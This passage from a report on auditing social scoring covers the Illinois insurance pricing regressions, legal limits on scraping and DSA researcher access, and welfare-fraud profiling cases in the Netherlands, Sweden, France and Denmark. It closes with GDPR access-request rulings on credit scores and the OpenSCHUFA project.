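For each insurer, Huang and Hooker ran a regression, which estimates how much each of several factors contributes to the price. They included the state's figure for average claims costs, whether the zip code was in Chicago, and whether most of its residents belonged to minorities. After adjusting for claims costs and location, they found that every insurer still charged more in the minority zip codes, by $34 to $158 a year, or 9% to 43%.

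The audit reversed the usual burden of proof. An insurer passed only if the data showed that its gap was within a tolerance of $18.51 a year and a price ratio between 0.80 and 1.25. If the sample was too small to tell, the verdict would be "insufficient information". This rule makes clean results more useful, because an insurer can't pass merely because the auditor collected too little data. All 34 insurers failed.

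#### The correction for fixed prices

The paper's main contribution is statistical. The usual margin of error treats a regression's errors as random noise. Huang and Hooker object that an insurer's pricing formula contains no noise, because the same driver at the same address always gets the same price. The errors come from the part of the formula that the regression failed to capture, and they may be larger in some kinds of zip code than in others.

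The usual formula for the uncertainty of the estimates uses a single average for the leftovers. The corrected version gives each zip code its own:

(XᵀX)⁻¹ (Σ xᵢxᵢᵀrᵢ²) (XᵀX)⁻¹

Here X is a table with one row of facts per zip code, xᵢ is the row for zip code i, and rᵢ is the difference between its actual price and the price the regression predicts. The researchers used a version of this formula that also adjusts for unusual zip codes. The corrected margins of error ranged from 0.69 to 1.78 times the usual ones, so the usual method understated the uncertainty for some insurers and overstated it for others. The gaps were statistically significant with either method.

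The correction mattered far more in a second test, which asked whether a seemingly neutral factor was standing in for race. Huang and Hooker ran each regression with and without the minority variable and checked how much the estimated effect of claims costs changed. If it shrank when they added the minority variable, claims costs had previously been absorbing some of the effect of race. To judge whether such a shift could be due to chance, they needed its variance:

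variance of the shift = variance of first estimate + variance of second estimate − 2 × covariance

The covariance measures how closely the two estimates move together. Standard practice leaves it out, as if the estimates came from separate data, although both come from the same prices. Including it reduced the margin of error by 92% on average and made all 34 shifts significant, when none had been before. Sixteen insurers also had a shift of more than 10%, the minimum Huang and Hooker had set for flagging a company. They treated each insurer as a separate audit, so they did not correct for multiple testing across companies.

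The test shows that the state's figure for claims costs and the racial make-up of an area overlap in explaining the 16 flagged insurers' prices. These insurers did not necessarily use claims costs as a substitute for race, since an outsider can't see which variables an insurer's formula contains. The overlap is a reason to ask each insurer what it uses.

Huang and Hooker present the results as an illustration of their method, not a definitive audit of any insurer. A zip code describes a neighbourhood, so a white teacher in a minority area would get the same high quote as her neighbours. The claims figures dated from 2012 to 2014 and were averages across companies, but each insurer has different customers and losses. The insurance industry made a similar objection to ProPublica's original analysis. Adjusting for legitimate factors that the researchers couldn't see might remove some of the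 gap.

An auditor looking for social scoring would have the same difficulty with scraped prices. She might show that people in certain streets pay more than the recorded risk explains, but not know whether the insurer was reacting to burglaries, unpaid bills or where people shop. A paired test could check these explanations one at a time, if the form included a question about the one being tested.

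### When a website's owner objects

Most large websites' terms of service forbid scraping and fake accounts. Depending on the country, an auditor who ignores the terms may be committing a crime, breaking a contract or only risking the loss of her account.

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed the access one has. Researchers who wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination with fake employer and job-seeker profiles sued the government because they feared the Act would apply to them. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court in Washington, D.C. decided that breaking a website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the Act, and dismissed the case because the researchers no longer had anything to fear from it.

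The Supreme Court narrowed the Act further in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It held that a police officer who searched a number plate database in return for money had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was allowed into the database, even though his purpose was improper. After this ruling, an auditor who reads public pages is fairly safe under the Act. The Court left open whether terms of service, as well as technical barriers, can put parts of a computer off limits.

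A company can stop an audit without going to court. Volunteers for the Ad Observatory, a project at New York University, installed a browser extension that copied the political ads Facebook showed them. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, which also cut off their other access to its data. Facebook argued that a privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, required it to act. The agency publicly contradicted this, pointing out that the agreement allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

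X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that had scraped posts to study hate speech on the platform. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al*, CCDH had accepted terms that prohibited scraping when it opened an account in 2019. X claimed breach of contract and, according to the Knight Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, argued that the research had cost it millions of dollars.

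In the ACLU's *Amici Curiae Brief* (2023), civil liberties groups argued that enforcing such terms against researchers would go against California's public policy. The court dismissed the suit in March 2024. X appealed, and the appeal court heard the case on 30 September 2026. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reported that the judges seemed sceptical, with one questioning X's claim for damages and another doubting that the group could be liable for publishing true information. The Knight Institute lists the case as awaiting a decision.

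X also lost in the trial court against Bright Data, a company that sells scraped data. *Elon Musk's Gifts to Web Scrapers* reports that the court dismissed all of X's claims, including breach of contract, partly out of concern that platforms could create monopolies over information. These cases suggest that American courts are reluctant to help platforms stop people from collecting public data, but an auditor could still be sued and have to pay for a defense.

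None of these rulings binds a European court. According to *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*, independent research on platforms in Europe was long legally uncertain and carried a risk of retaliation. The Digital Services Act has since given some researchers a right to collect public data, but they must also comply with data protection law.

### The auditor's own duties under the GDPR

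An auditor who scrapes pages about named people is processing personal data, even if the pages are public. Under the GDPR she needs a legal ground, such as legitimate interest or research in the public interest. She must collect no more than she needs, keep it secure, and delete it or remove the names when her work allows. Normally she must also inform the people concerned, though researchers are exempt if this would take disproportionate effort, as it would for 2.5 million Twitter users.

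The rules are stricter for sensitive data such as health, ethnic origin or political opinions, and for data about criminal offences. A study of social scoring is likely to need some of this data. Republishing the names on a blacklist would also add to the punishment of the people listed. Exceptions for journalism differ between member states.

Le Merrer and colleagues shortened account names in their paper and released an anonymised version of their data, but their program for predicting restrictions still evaluated people from their online behaviour. An auditor who did the same in the EU to find out whether someone else was profiling people would probably be profiling them too, as the GDPR defines it.

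Fake accounts involve less personal data because the account holder doesn't exist. But they may still collect posts by real people, to whom the auditor has the same duties. The insurance quotes from Illinois pose hardly any problem because they describe an invented driver and averages for whole neighbourhoods.

### Access under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers two kinds of access to data from very large online platforms and search engines. Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see on the platform and has applied since 2023. Article 40(4) covers internal data, for which researchers must apply through a national regulator. This second route became fully available only in October 2025 (Marsh and Seiling, 2026, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*).

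For public data, researchers must be independent of commercial interests and able to protect the data, which they may use only for research that contributes to understanding systemic risks in the EU. These risks include harm to fundamental rights, so a study of social scoring on a large platform would probably qualify. Researchers don't have to belong to a university or live in the EU.

#### The fine on X

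On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaching the Act, including €40 million for failures in researcher access. Marsh and Seiling report that X had accepted only 4.7% of applications as of May 2024 and had three part-time employees assessing them.

X's terms of service forbade automated collection without a separate agreement, and X argued that researchers could ask for permission. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) rejected this argument because waiting for permission would be an undue delay. A researcher who meets the conditions may therefore scrape public data without asking first. X may still detect and block her program, and she would then have to prove that she qualifies.

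The official route can also restrict what an auditor does with her evidence. The Commission's decision quotes X's terms as of June 2024, which barred researchers who obtained data through its interface from sharing it outside their organisation, except with parties permitted under the Act or where the law required it. That would be a problem for a campaign group that wanted to give its data to an affected person's lawyer. Marsh and Seiling point out that it is also unclear how strictly the outputs of such research must be limited to the study of systemic risks.

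#### Enforcement in 2026

Researchers have also gone to court themselves. On 17 February 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Berlin ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit organisation, access to public data for research on the Hungarian elections. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026), written by members of the legal and research teams, explains that the court treated access as a right researchers can enforce and let them sue where they work instead of in Ireland, where X has its European base.

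The court rejected X's argument that the applicant was not a researcher because it was an activist organisation. This may help the unions and campaign groups that often carry out audits. Speed also matters, as the organisation had lost an earlier case by waiting too long to seek an urgent order. Other German courts do not have to follow the ruling, and Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, considers it unsettled whether private parties can enforce the Act.

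The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) announced on 16 July that X would provide free access, process applications faster and stop prohibiting eligible researchers from scraping public data. X has six months to make these changes, and an independent audit will follow. The board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient. EUR-Lex's *Case T-120/26* (2026) shows that X.AI Holdings, one of the companies to which the Commission addressed its decision, has asked the EU courts to annul it. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the United States will join the challenge.

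Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, warn that X has promised only to remove the ban on scraping from its terms and could still block scrapers by technical means. They also found serious gaps in the official research interfaces of Instagram and TikTok. They ran fake accounts on both platforms during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections, recorded everything the platforms sent to the accounts, and then requested the same posts through the interfaces.

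Instagram's interface left out 49% of the posts because the accounts that published them had too few followers. TikTok's interface provided only 32 of the 186 data fields that its website sends to a user's browser. The missing fields included moderation labels and flags showing that a post's reach had been reduced. These are especially valuable to an auditor because they come close to showing a hidden classification directly. They describe posts, not people, but the auditor could check whether a platform attaches them more often to certain users' posts.

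It is uncertain whether the right to public data covers this kind of collection. Bekavac and Palmieri argue that a platform's recommendations to its users, and the data it sends to their devices, should count as public. A platform could reply that a feed made for one account is not public in the ordinary sense. The Commission's reasoning about scraping also doesn't clearly allow an auditor to break a platform's rules against fake accounts.

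#### Who has to give access

The right applies only to services the Commission has designated as very large, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts their number at about 25. They include Booking.com, Zalando, Temu and AliExpress as well as social networks. Peers notes that the Commission added ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit in August 2026.

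The shops and the travel site are the more promising places to look for social scoring, but their public pages show products and reviews, not how the company assesses its customers. An auditor would need internal data under Article 40(4), and she would have to request specific data without knowing what the platform holds. *The Great Data Standoff*, by Goanta, Zannettou and colleagues, calls this problem a standoff.

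Banks, insurers, landlords and welfare offices have no such duty under the Act, however many people they serve. An auditor can scrape what they publish, subject to the GDPR and their terms of use, but they rarely publish decisions about individuals. Welfare outcomes are more likely to appear as totals in official statistics.

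## Statistics on who is investigated for welfare fraud

Several of the Commission's examples of banned scoring come from public benefits, such as systems that look for fraud in childcare benefits or student housing grants. Outsiders can't test these systems with invented claimants, who would fail a benefit office's identity checks. But agencies record whom they investigate and what they find, and group totals from these records sometimes become public. An outsider can then compare how often an agency investigates each group with how often it finds that people in that group broke the rules.

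### Comparing suspicion with results

Suppose a welfare office releases these figures about claimants who moved house in the past year and claimants who stayed put.

| | Moved | Stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Investigations | 600 | 200 |
| Investigations that found a breach | 60 | 40 |
| Success rate | 10% | 20% |
| Investigations that found nothing | 540 | 160 |

Claimants who had moved were three times as likely to be investigated, but those investigations succeeded only half as often. The office appears to act on weaker grounds when a claimant has moved. Economists call this comparison of success rates an outcome test and have often used it to study police searches.

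The office can find breaches only among the people it investigates. It caught more movers than stayers because it investigated three times as many movers, so the higher count doesn't show that movers cheat more. With 600 investigations in each group and the same success rates, it would have caught 60 movers and 120 stayers. A model trained on the office's past findings could reproduce this distortion in its scores.

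The figures also don't prove that the office was unfair to movers. It could have investigated everyone with at least a 10% chance of having broken the rules, whether or not they had moved, and still produced the table above. If 600 movers each had a chance of exactly 10%, the office would find about 60 breaches. If 100 stayers each had a chance of 10% and another 100 each had a chance of 30%, it would find about 10 + 30 = 40. The breach rates would then be 10% for movers and 20% for stayers, because a group's rate depends on how far its members are above the threshold as well as on the threshold itself.

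Random checks solve part of this problem. If the office also investigates a random sample of each group, an outsider can estimate how common breaches are in each group. This requires the office to have made such checks and to release the results by group.

### Dutch student grants

Dutch students who live away from their parents get a larger grant, and some claim it while still living at home. From 2012 to 2023 the Education Executive Agency (DUO) used a risk profile to look for these students. According to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025), the profile gave each student between 0 and 180 points for type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and those who lived near their parents scored higher. DUO staff then went through the students in order of score and chose by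 hand whom to check, and inspectors visited the chosen students' addresses.

DUO kept no record of students' origins, so in 2023 reporters from the Higher Education Press Agency, Investico and NOSop3 asked 70 defence lawyers about their clients. Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases* reports that 32 of them shared information. These lawyers had defended students in 376 court cases over the grant, and they reported that the student had a migration background in 367 of them, or 98%.

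The survey was crude. More than half the lawyers gave no information, those who did had to judge their clients' backgrounds themselves, and students who go to court may differ from the others DUO accused. But these flaws could hardly explain the whole difference between the survey's higher figure and the 28% of all grant recipients in 2014 who had a migration background.

Erasmus Magazine's *SP calls for DUO checks to be paused* reported that DUO at first said origin played no role because the algorithm did not include it, and that DUO would not disclose exactly how the algorithm worked. The education ministry then commissioned a study from the accountancy firm PwC, which had to use migration statistics for whole postcodes. In March 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination, meaning that an apparently neutral rule had put one group at a particular disadvantage.

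#### What the official statistics added

Two months later, Statistics Netherlands supplied totals on the origins of more than 300,000 grant recipients. Algorithm Audit, a non-profit that DUO had engaged, used these totals in its *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) to follow the students of 2014 through the whole process.

| Stage of the process, 2014 | Students | Share with a non-European background |
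|---|---|---|
| Received the grant | 248,650 | 22.0% |
| Got a high-risk label from the profile | 42,800 | 36.0% |
| Selected by staff for a check | 2,810 | 63.2% |
| Visit found no misuse | 1,570 | 45.5% |
| Visit found misuse | 1,240 | 86.3% |

Students with a non-European background were 2.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high-risk label, but 6.2 times as likely to be selected for a check. They were also 3.0 times as likely to receive a visit that found nothing. In 2014 and three later years, they made up 79% to 85% of the students who formally objected to DUO's findings. The lawyers' figure of 98% was therefore probably too high, but the reporters were right about the pattern.

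The staff's choices added more to the gap than the profile did. Even among students labelled high-risk, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be selected as those of Dutch origin. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced. DUO's working instructions may have contributed, for instance by exempting student houses from visits. How much of the gap came from the score matters under the ban, but an outsider who saw only the final selection might have attributed the whole gap to the score.

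Taken alone, an outcome test on the same figures suggests the opposite, that DUO was too lenient towards students with a non-European background. By the counts in the table, visits found misuse by about 60% of the visited students in that group and about 17% of the others.

That conclusion would be rash. These students may have misused the grant more often, staff may have picked clearer cases among them, or inspectors may have been quicker to conclude that they were cheating. Algorithm Audit couldn't separate these explanations, because DUO's random sample was too small and there was no way to test the visits for bias. The visits also weren't a neutral measure of who had misused the grant. DUO sometimes relied on asking neighbours whether they ever saw the student, and it lost one in four court cases.

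An outsider could not have produced the official figures alone, because Statistics Netherlands needed to know which students DUO had scored and selected. But the lawyers' survey led the minister to promise the closer examination that eventually produced those figures.

#### Looking for a disadvantaged group without knowing its name

Holstege and colleagues later tried to find the disadvantaged students without using data on origin. Their program sorts students into groups with similar education, age and distance from their parents, and keeps splitting the group in which high-risk labels vary most. They set aside 20% of the data to test whether the differences the program found were real.

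The program divided about 215,000 students from 2014 into three groups. In one group, 50% had a high-risk label, compared with 19% and 3% in the others. An estimated 41% of that group had a non-European background, compared with 17% and 10%.

This approach suits social scoring, where an auditor often doesn't know in advance whom a score harms. But the program sorted students by the same three facts that DUO's profile used, so it was almost certain to find large differences. An auditor who had to guess the relevant facts would have a harder task, and would also need a separate record for each student. In this case, those records came from DUO.

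#### Consequences, and the problem of the fixed points list

The Dutch government announced a €61 million compensation plan in 2024. That October, a court ruled that evidence from a discriminatory control process was invalid, according to *DUO CUB*, a timeline of the case. In November, the data protection authority found that DUO had broken the GDPR, as DataGuidance's *Netherlands* reported.

Even so, the ban on social scoring would probably not have covered the profile, because DUO used a fixed points list rather than an AI system. Holstege and colleagues list the AI Act among the laws that prohibit this type of profiling, and the Commission's example about student housing grants closely resembles the case, but that example assumes an AI system. The statistics could not have shown which kind of system DUO used, because a machine-learning model that selected the same students would have produced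 the same totals.

Amnesty International's *Netherlands* concluded that the system discriminated by socio-economic status as well as race. Discrimination by socio-economic status would count under the ban on social scoring, which isn't limited to protected groups.

### Parental benefit checks in Sweden

The Swedish Social Insurance Agency used machine learning to score parents who claimed a benefit for staying at home with a sick child, and a high enough score automatically led to an investigation. In November 2024, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2024) and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* published an analysis of whom the model selected.

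The reporters had been asking the agency for information since 2021. It would not even say how many people the model had flagged, because it said fraudsters could exploit the answer. The reporters tested the agency by requesting figures it had already published in its annual reports, and it replied that these were confidential. They got their data from ISF, the inspectorate that supervises the agency. ISF had used the same data for a critical report in 2018.

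The data covered 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017. The model had selected 5,082 of them, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random. ISF supplied separate breakdowns by sex, income, education, country of birth and foreign background (being born abroad or having two parents born abroad).

Lighthouse Reports applied six definitions of fairness. The table gives three of the measures as ratios, so a value of 2 means the measure is twice as high for the first group as for the second.

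| Groups compared | Chance of selection by the model | Chance of selection for people who had made no mistake | Share of selections that found a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women / men | Over 1.5 | Over 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign / Swedish background | Almost 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No degree / degree | 3.3 | Over 3 | 1.19 |
| Income below / above the median | 3.0 | Over 3 | 1.09 |

The middle column shows the chance that the model selected an applicant who had done nothing wrong. The reporters estimated this by using the random sample to work out how many of the 977,730 applicants belonged to each group and how many had made mistakes. The chance was small for everyone, since the model selected only about 0.5% of applicants, but it was much larger for some groups than for others.

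The last column is the outcome test, and it favours the agency in three of the four comparisons. The model was right more often when it selected people with a foreign background than when it selected people with a Swedish background. An agency that cares mainly about finding mistakes could defend its model on that basis, but someone who cares about innocent people would object to the results in the middle column. Under many conditions no model can satisfy both criteria, so the figures aren't enough to settle the argument.

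The model's more frequent selection of women is harder to explain away. Women made no more mistakes than men in the random sample, and the model was right slightly less often when it selected women than when it selected men. But the sample was small. If about a fifth of applications contain a mistake, a difference of up to five percentage points between women's and men's mistake rates could have gone undetected.

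#### Mistakes, fraud and the agency's own test

Case workers checking a random sample found that 20.2% of applications included at least one day that the agency should not have paid for, but they did not investigate whether the parents had meant to cheat. To estimate fraud, the agency counted every application with two or more wrong days as intentional, which classified nearly a quarter of the faulty applications as fraud. With a threshold of four days, the figure would have been just over 6%. An outcome test depends on how wrongdoing is defined, and here the agency that ran the model chose the definition.

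The agency had also designed its own fairness test, which the reporters ran on the same data. The first step compares a group's share of the random sample with its share of the people the model selected. A group fails this step if its share doubles, halves or changes by more than 30 percentage points. Only people with higher education failed, because their share had halved. They passed the second step, which compares a group's share of the selections with its share of the mistakes found, so the model was acceptable by the agency's standard. Lighthouse Reports pointed out that the first step would let a model select nearly four times as many women as men.

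#### The agency's reply and what followed

The agency did not dispute the analysis, but argued that wrongly selecting people does not disadvantage them because a human investigator always makes the final decision. But the Commission counts an extra fraud check as unfavourable treatment.

The Swedish data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry in June 2025. Its letter to the agency, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), cited the Lighthouse article as one reason. The agency replied in September that it had stopped using the model a little over a month earlier. In *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), dated 18 November, IMY closed the case without deciding whether the model had been lawful.

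A spokesperson told Computer Weekly (*Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*) that the agency had suspended the model to assess whether it complied with the AI Act. The agency had no plans to resume using it, partly because employers now send it data on absences. The statistics had helped to bring about an inquiry, but the agency stopped using the model before anyone ruled on it.

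Other sources supply some of the evidence missing from the statistics. In a report to the government, the Swedish Social Insurance Agency (Försäkringskassan, 2025) acknowledged that it used supervised machine learning to a limited extent for its risk profiles. That would be strong evidence of an AI system. The automatic investigations also link the score to the treatment. But the agency never disclosed the model's input variables, so outsiders could not tell whether any of the data came from an unrelated context. The model may have used education directly or responded to something common among people without degrees, such as irregular working hours.

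Swedish agencies seldom produce such statistics themselves. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Ethnic discrimination* (2026) examined seven of them, including the Social Insurance Agency, and found that they did too little to check their own decisions for ethnic discrimination, partly because they were unsure which methods data protection law allows. The government agreed that problems could go undetected and instructed the Equality Ombudsman to support the agencies.

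IMY has since opened a review of another welfare system, an AI tool that the Public Employment Service uses to assess jobseekers for a support programme (Lund, 2026, *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens AI*, 5 November). The tool's purpose resembles the one in the Commission's labour agency example, though the tool might not use unrelated data.

In Britain, which the AI Act does not bind, the Public Law Project used a freedom of information request to obtain the Department for Work and Pensions' own assessment of a model that vets Universal Credit payments. Computer Weekly reports that the department found statistically significant disparities for every protected characteristic it analysed, including age, disability and nationality. An outsider may therefore do well to ask for an agency's fairness tests before asking for its raw data.

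### Rotterdam and France, where outsiders saw the model

WIRED and Lighthouse Reports (2023) obtained the algorithm that the city of Rotterdam used until 2021 to predict benefit fraud, along with the data behind it and the handbook of the data scientists who ran it. Lighthouse Reports (2023) describes using freedom of information laws and the courts to force such disclosures.

The model used 315 facts about each person, including age, sex and language skills, whether they played sports, and how long their last relationship had lasted. A table of investigations by sex or origin could not have revealed that the welfare office was considering people's sporting habits. An auditor who can show that it was has most of the evidence needed to argue that the data came from an unrelated context.

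With a working copy of the model, the reporters could also run paired tests, changing one fact about a claimant and measuring how far the score moved. Welfare offices normally make such tests difficult. The tests separate the effect of being a woman from that of having children or a low income, which was not possible with the Swedish data. The reporters concluded that the model discriminated by ethnicity and sex.

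In France, the family benefits agency CNAF scores millions of households to decide whom to check. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained the code of older versions of the scoring algorithm and published it in November 2023. The code listed the variables and their weights. A low income, unemployment or an address in a poor neighbourhood raised a person's score, as did having a job while receiving the allowance for disabled adults.

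With the code public, CNAF and its critics can argue about these weights from the same facts, but the legal question of whether the extra checks are justified remains difficult. Income helps determine many benefits, so CNAF can argue that it is relevant. Claimants whose income changes often also have more to report and more chances to make a mistake. Critics can reply that the score then punishes people for being poor.

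In October 2024, fifteen organisations, including La Quadrature du Net and Amnesty, asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop the scoring. They relied on data protection and discrimination law. The ban on social scoring did not yet apply.

Lighthouse Reports had access to code in its Dutch and French investigations, but notes that it never learned whether the people flagged by the models had committed fraud. It could therefore show why a score was high, but not how often the suspicion was wrong. In Sweden, it had data on those outcomes but no access to the model.

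### Denmark's benefit controls

The most direct accusation of social scoring is in Amnesty's *Coded Injustice* (November 2024), which argued that the fraud controls of Denmark's benefits authority, Udbetaling Danmark (UDK), probably amount to social scoring and should fall under the ban. UDK rejected this but, according to Amnesty, did not properly explain why.

Amnesty built its case mainly on documents and interviews, and also drew on earlier work by Lighthouse Reports and others. Its research lasted from May 2022 to April 2024, according to its account published by the investigative journalism network GIJN. WIRED and Lighthouse Reports found, in an article available from the Rainforest Journalism Fund, that the authority's data-mining unit had gone from using three state databases to nine. The unit uses machine-learning models to predict who may be cheating from data on people's taxes,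 homes, cars, relationships, employers, travel and citizenship.

That is better evidence of an AI system, and of where its data come from, than the Dutch or Swedish statistics provide. But the breadth of the data doesn't settle whether the system performs social scoring, because some of the data may be relevant to benefit claims. One of the models Amnesty criticised tries to identify people who claim to be single but live with a partner. Where someone lives is plainly relevant if the benefit is only for single parents. Travel records may also be relevant if claimants have to live in Denmark.

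Amnesty has a stronger case against a model that singles out people with ties to countries outside the European Economic Area. Foreign ties are not evidence of fraud, and the Commission's examples of unacceptable indicators include the nationality of a claimant's spouse. UDK could still answer that it uses the model to find undeclared stays abroad, which can end a person's right to a benefit.

Statistics on whom UDK investigated, and what it found, would help to test that answer. If checks on people with foreign ties found undeclared stays no more often than random checks did, there would be little to justify the model. If they found them more often, UDK would have a better defence, but a court would still need to know whether the model had flagged people for their travel or their citizenship.

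## Data access requests and pooled personal records

People flagged by one of the Danish models can ask the authority what data it holds on them. Article 15 of the GDPR lets people find out whether an organisation is processing data about them and get a free copy of that data. The organisation normally has a month to reply, or three months if the request is complicated. Most of the methods so far had to infer a score from how people fared, but the reply to a data access request may contain the score itself.

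| What she can ask for | What the answer could show about social scoring |
|---|---|
| The data about her, including any score or label | That someone evaluated or classified her, and which behaviour or traits they recorded |
| The source of any data she did not supply herself | Whether the data came from an unrelated context |
| Who received the data | Who might have acted on the score |
| How long the organisation keeps the data | Whether the evaluation could cover a period of time |
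| The logic and consequences of an automated decision | How her data led to the score, and what the score did to her |

The source of the data is especially valuable because outside tests rarely reveal it and half of the ban's last element depends on it. However, the organisation only has to disclose what it knows about the source. The right to an explanation, in the last row of the table, is the most contested because it depends on whether there was an automated decision. Two judgments by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), both about credit scores, largely define that right.

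### When a score is itself a decision

SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, predicts how reliably people will pay their bills and sells these predictions as scores to banks, phone companies and shops. By its own count it stores data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in the country, as the consumer federation vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) notes.

In the CJEU case *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and described its method in broad terms. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and said its customers made the actual decisions.

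If SCHUFA was right that only the lender had made a decision, nobody had to explain how the score was calculated, because the lender didn't know. The CJEU held instead that producing a score is an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

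A company that produces such a score therefore has to explain it. It also needs a special justification, because the GDPR prohibits fully automated decisions with significant effects unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. FPF points out that the Commission's guidelines use the SCHUFA case to illustrate the kind of evaluation the ban on social scoring can cover.

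The right to an explanation is narrower than the ban in one respect, because it applies only when the score largely determines the decision. A caseworker who takes a score seriously but sometimes overrules it could be engaged in social scoring even though the claimant has no right to an explanation. The claimant could still demand the score, the data behind it and the source of that data.

### What a company has to explain

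An Austrian phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the agency answered her questions with a score showing very good credit standing and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". Either the agency had sent her a different score from the one used to refuse her, or it had left out whatever led to a refusal despite a good score.

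An Austrian court decided in October 2019 that the agency owed her more information. The city authority responsible for enforcing that decision then found that the agency had done enough, although it had added nothing. A second court appointed an expert, who listed what the customer would need:

- the data the agency had used about her
- the mathematical formula
- the value she got for each factor
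- the ranges within which different facts counted the same

The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answers.

The CJEU held in February 2025 that a person scored by an agency could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied", clear enough for them to understand which of their data the agency had used and how. Neither a bare formula nor a description of every step would meet this standard, because the person could not be expected to follow either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell them how far different data would have changed the result.

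That would be a paired test that the company runs on itself. If the agency told her that she would have got the contract at an address across town, she would learn something that an outsider might need hundreds of applications to discover. But she would have to trust the agency's answer, and this agency had already sent her a score that contradicted its own assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to the profile the agency had actually used, and to an explanation of why it differed from the one she received.

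A company can't refuse an access request merely by invoking trade secrets. The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access wherever a trade secret was at stake. The company has to show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. This review may be more useful to an auditor than the explanation itself, because a well-targeted request can get an official to look at material that outsiders never see. But the process is slow, and in the Austrian case, which concerned a phone contract, more than five years passed between the first Austrian ruling and the CJEU's judgment.

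The Court had already ruled in 2023, in a case about another Austrian scorer, CRIF, that conflicts with other people's rights should not result in withholding everything. The Austrian privacy organisation noyb has also challenged where CRIF's data came from. In 2023 the national data protection authority agreed with noyb that an address broker had unlawfully supplied CRIF with personal details the broker held for marketing. An outsider could hardly have discovered this by comparing credit refusals, and it is close to what she would need to show that data came from an unrelated context.

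### Drivers and a restricted user in Amsterdam

Gig workers were using these rights before either judgment. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, which handled the drivers' data through Dutch subsidiaries. Ola assigned each driver a "fraud probability score" and an earnings profile. The court ordered Ola to explain how it used both in automated decisions about which drivers got which rides.

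The drivers had confirmation that a named score existed and could affect their work, neither of which they could have learned from their earnings. It would still have been hard to call this social scoring. Ola built the fraud score from a driver's Ola trips and used it to allocate Ola trips, so the score stayed within one context, and the drivers would have had to argue that the treatment was unjustified or disproportionate.

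In a related case, Uber argued that its staff had made the decisions to remove drivers from its app for alleged fraud. The court found that the staff's role had been little more than symbolic. People can therefore challenge a company's claim that a human makes the decisions, though these drivers had to sue to do so.

Danny Mekić, a Dutch privacy researcher, used the same route against X. In October 2023 X made his account harder to find after he shared an article about a proposed EU law against child sexual abuse material. He learned of the restriction from other people, and X explained little when he asked about it. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court held that the restriction was an automated decision that significantly affected him, partly because he used the account for his work. It ordered X to give him his data and explain the decision. In a separate judgment, it found that X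 had also broken its contract with him and the Digital Services Act.

The researchers who scraped 2.5 million Twitter profiles could not find out why any particular user was restricted. Mekić could demand the reason for his own restriction, but he could not learn from the answer how X treats other people.

### Three thousand donated credit reports

One person's reply to a data access request reveals little about how a scoring system works, so campaigners have asked many people to pool their replies. In early 2018 the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany and AlgorithmWatch launched OpenSCHUFA, which aimed to reconstruct SCHUFA's formula from donated credit reports. People sent more than 30,000 requests to SCHUFA through the project, according to the Open Knowledge Foundation (2018), and donated just over 3,000 of the replies. *Spiegel Online* and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk analysed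 the data. AlgorithmWatch's *SCHUFA, a black box* puts the number of reports they used at about 2,000, while a *Spiegel* headline gives 2,800.

The reporters found that a number of people had poor scores although SCHUFA had no negative information about them, such as an unpaid debt. For almost a quarter of the donors, SCHUFA had at most three pieces of information, yet it gave their scores to two decimal places. It also used several versions of its scores at once, and in one case two versions differed by up to 10%. A customer could therefore get a worse score because her bank was still buying an old version.

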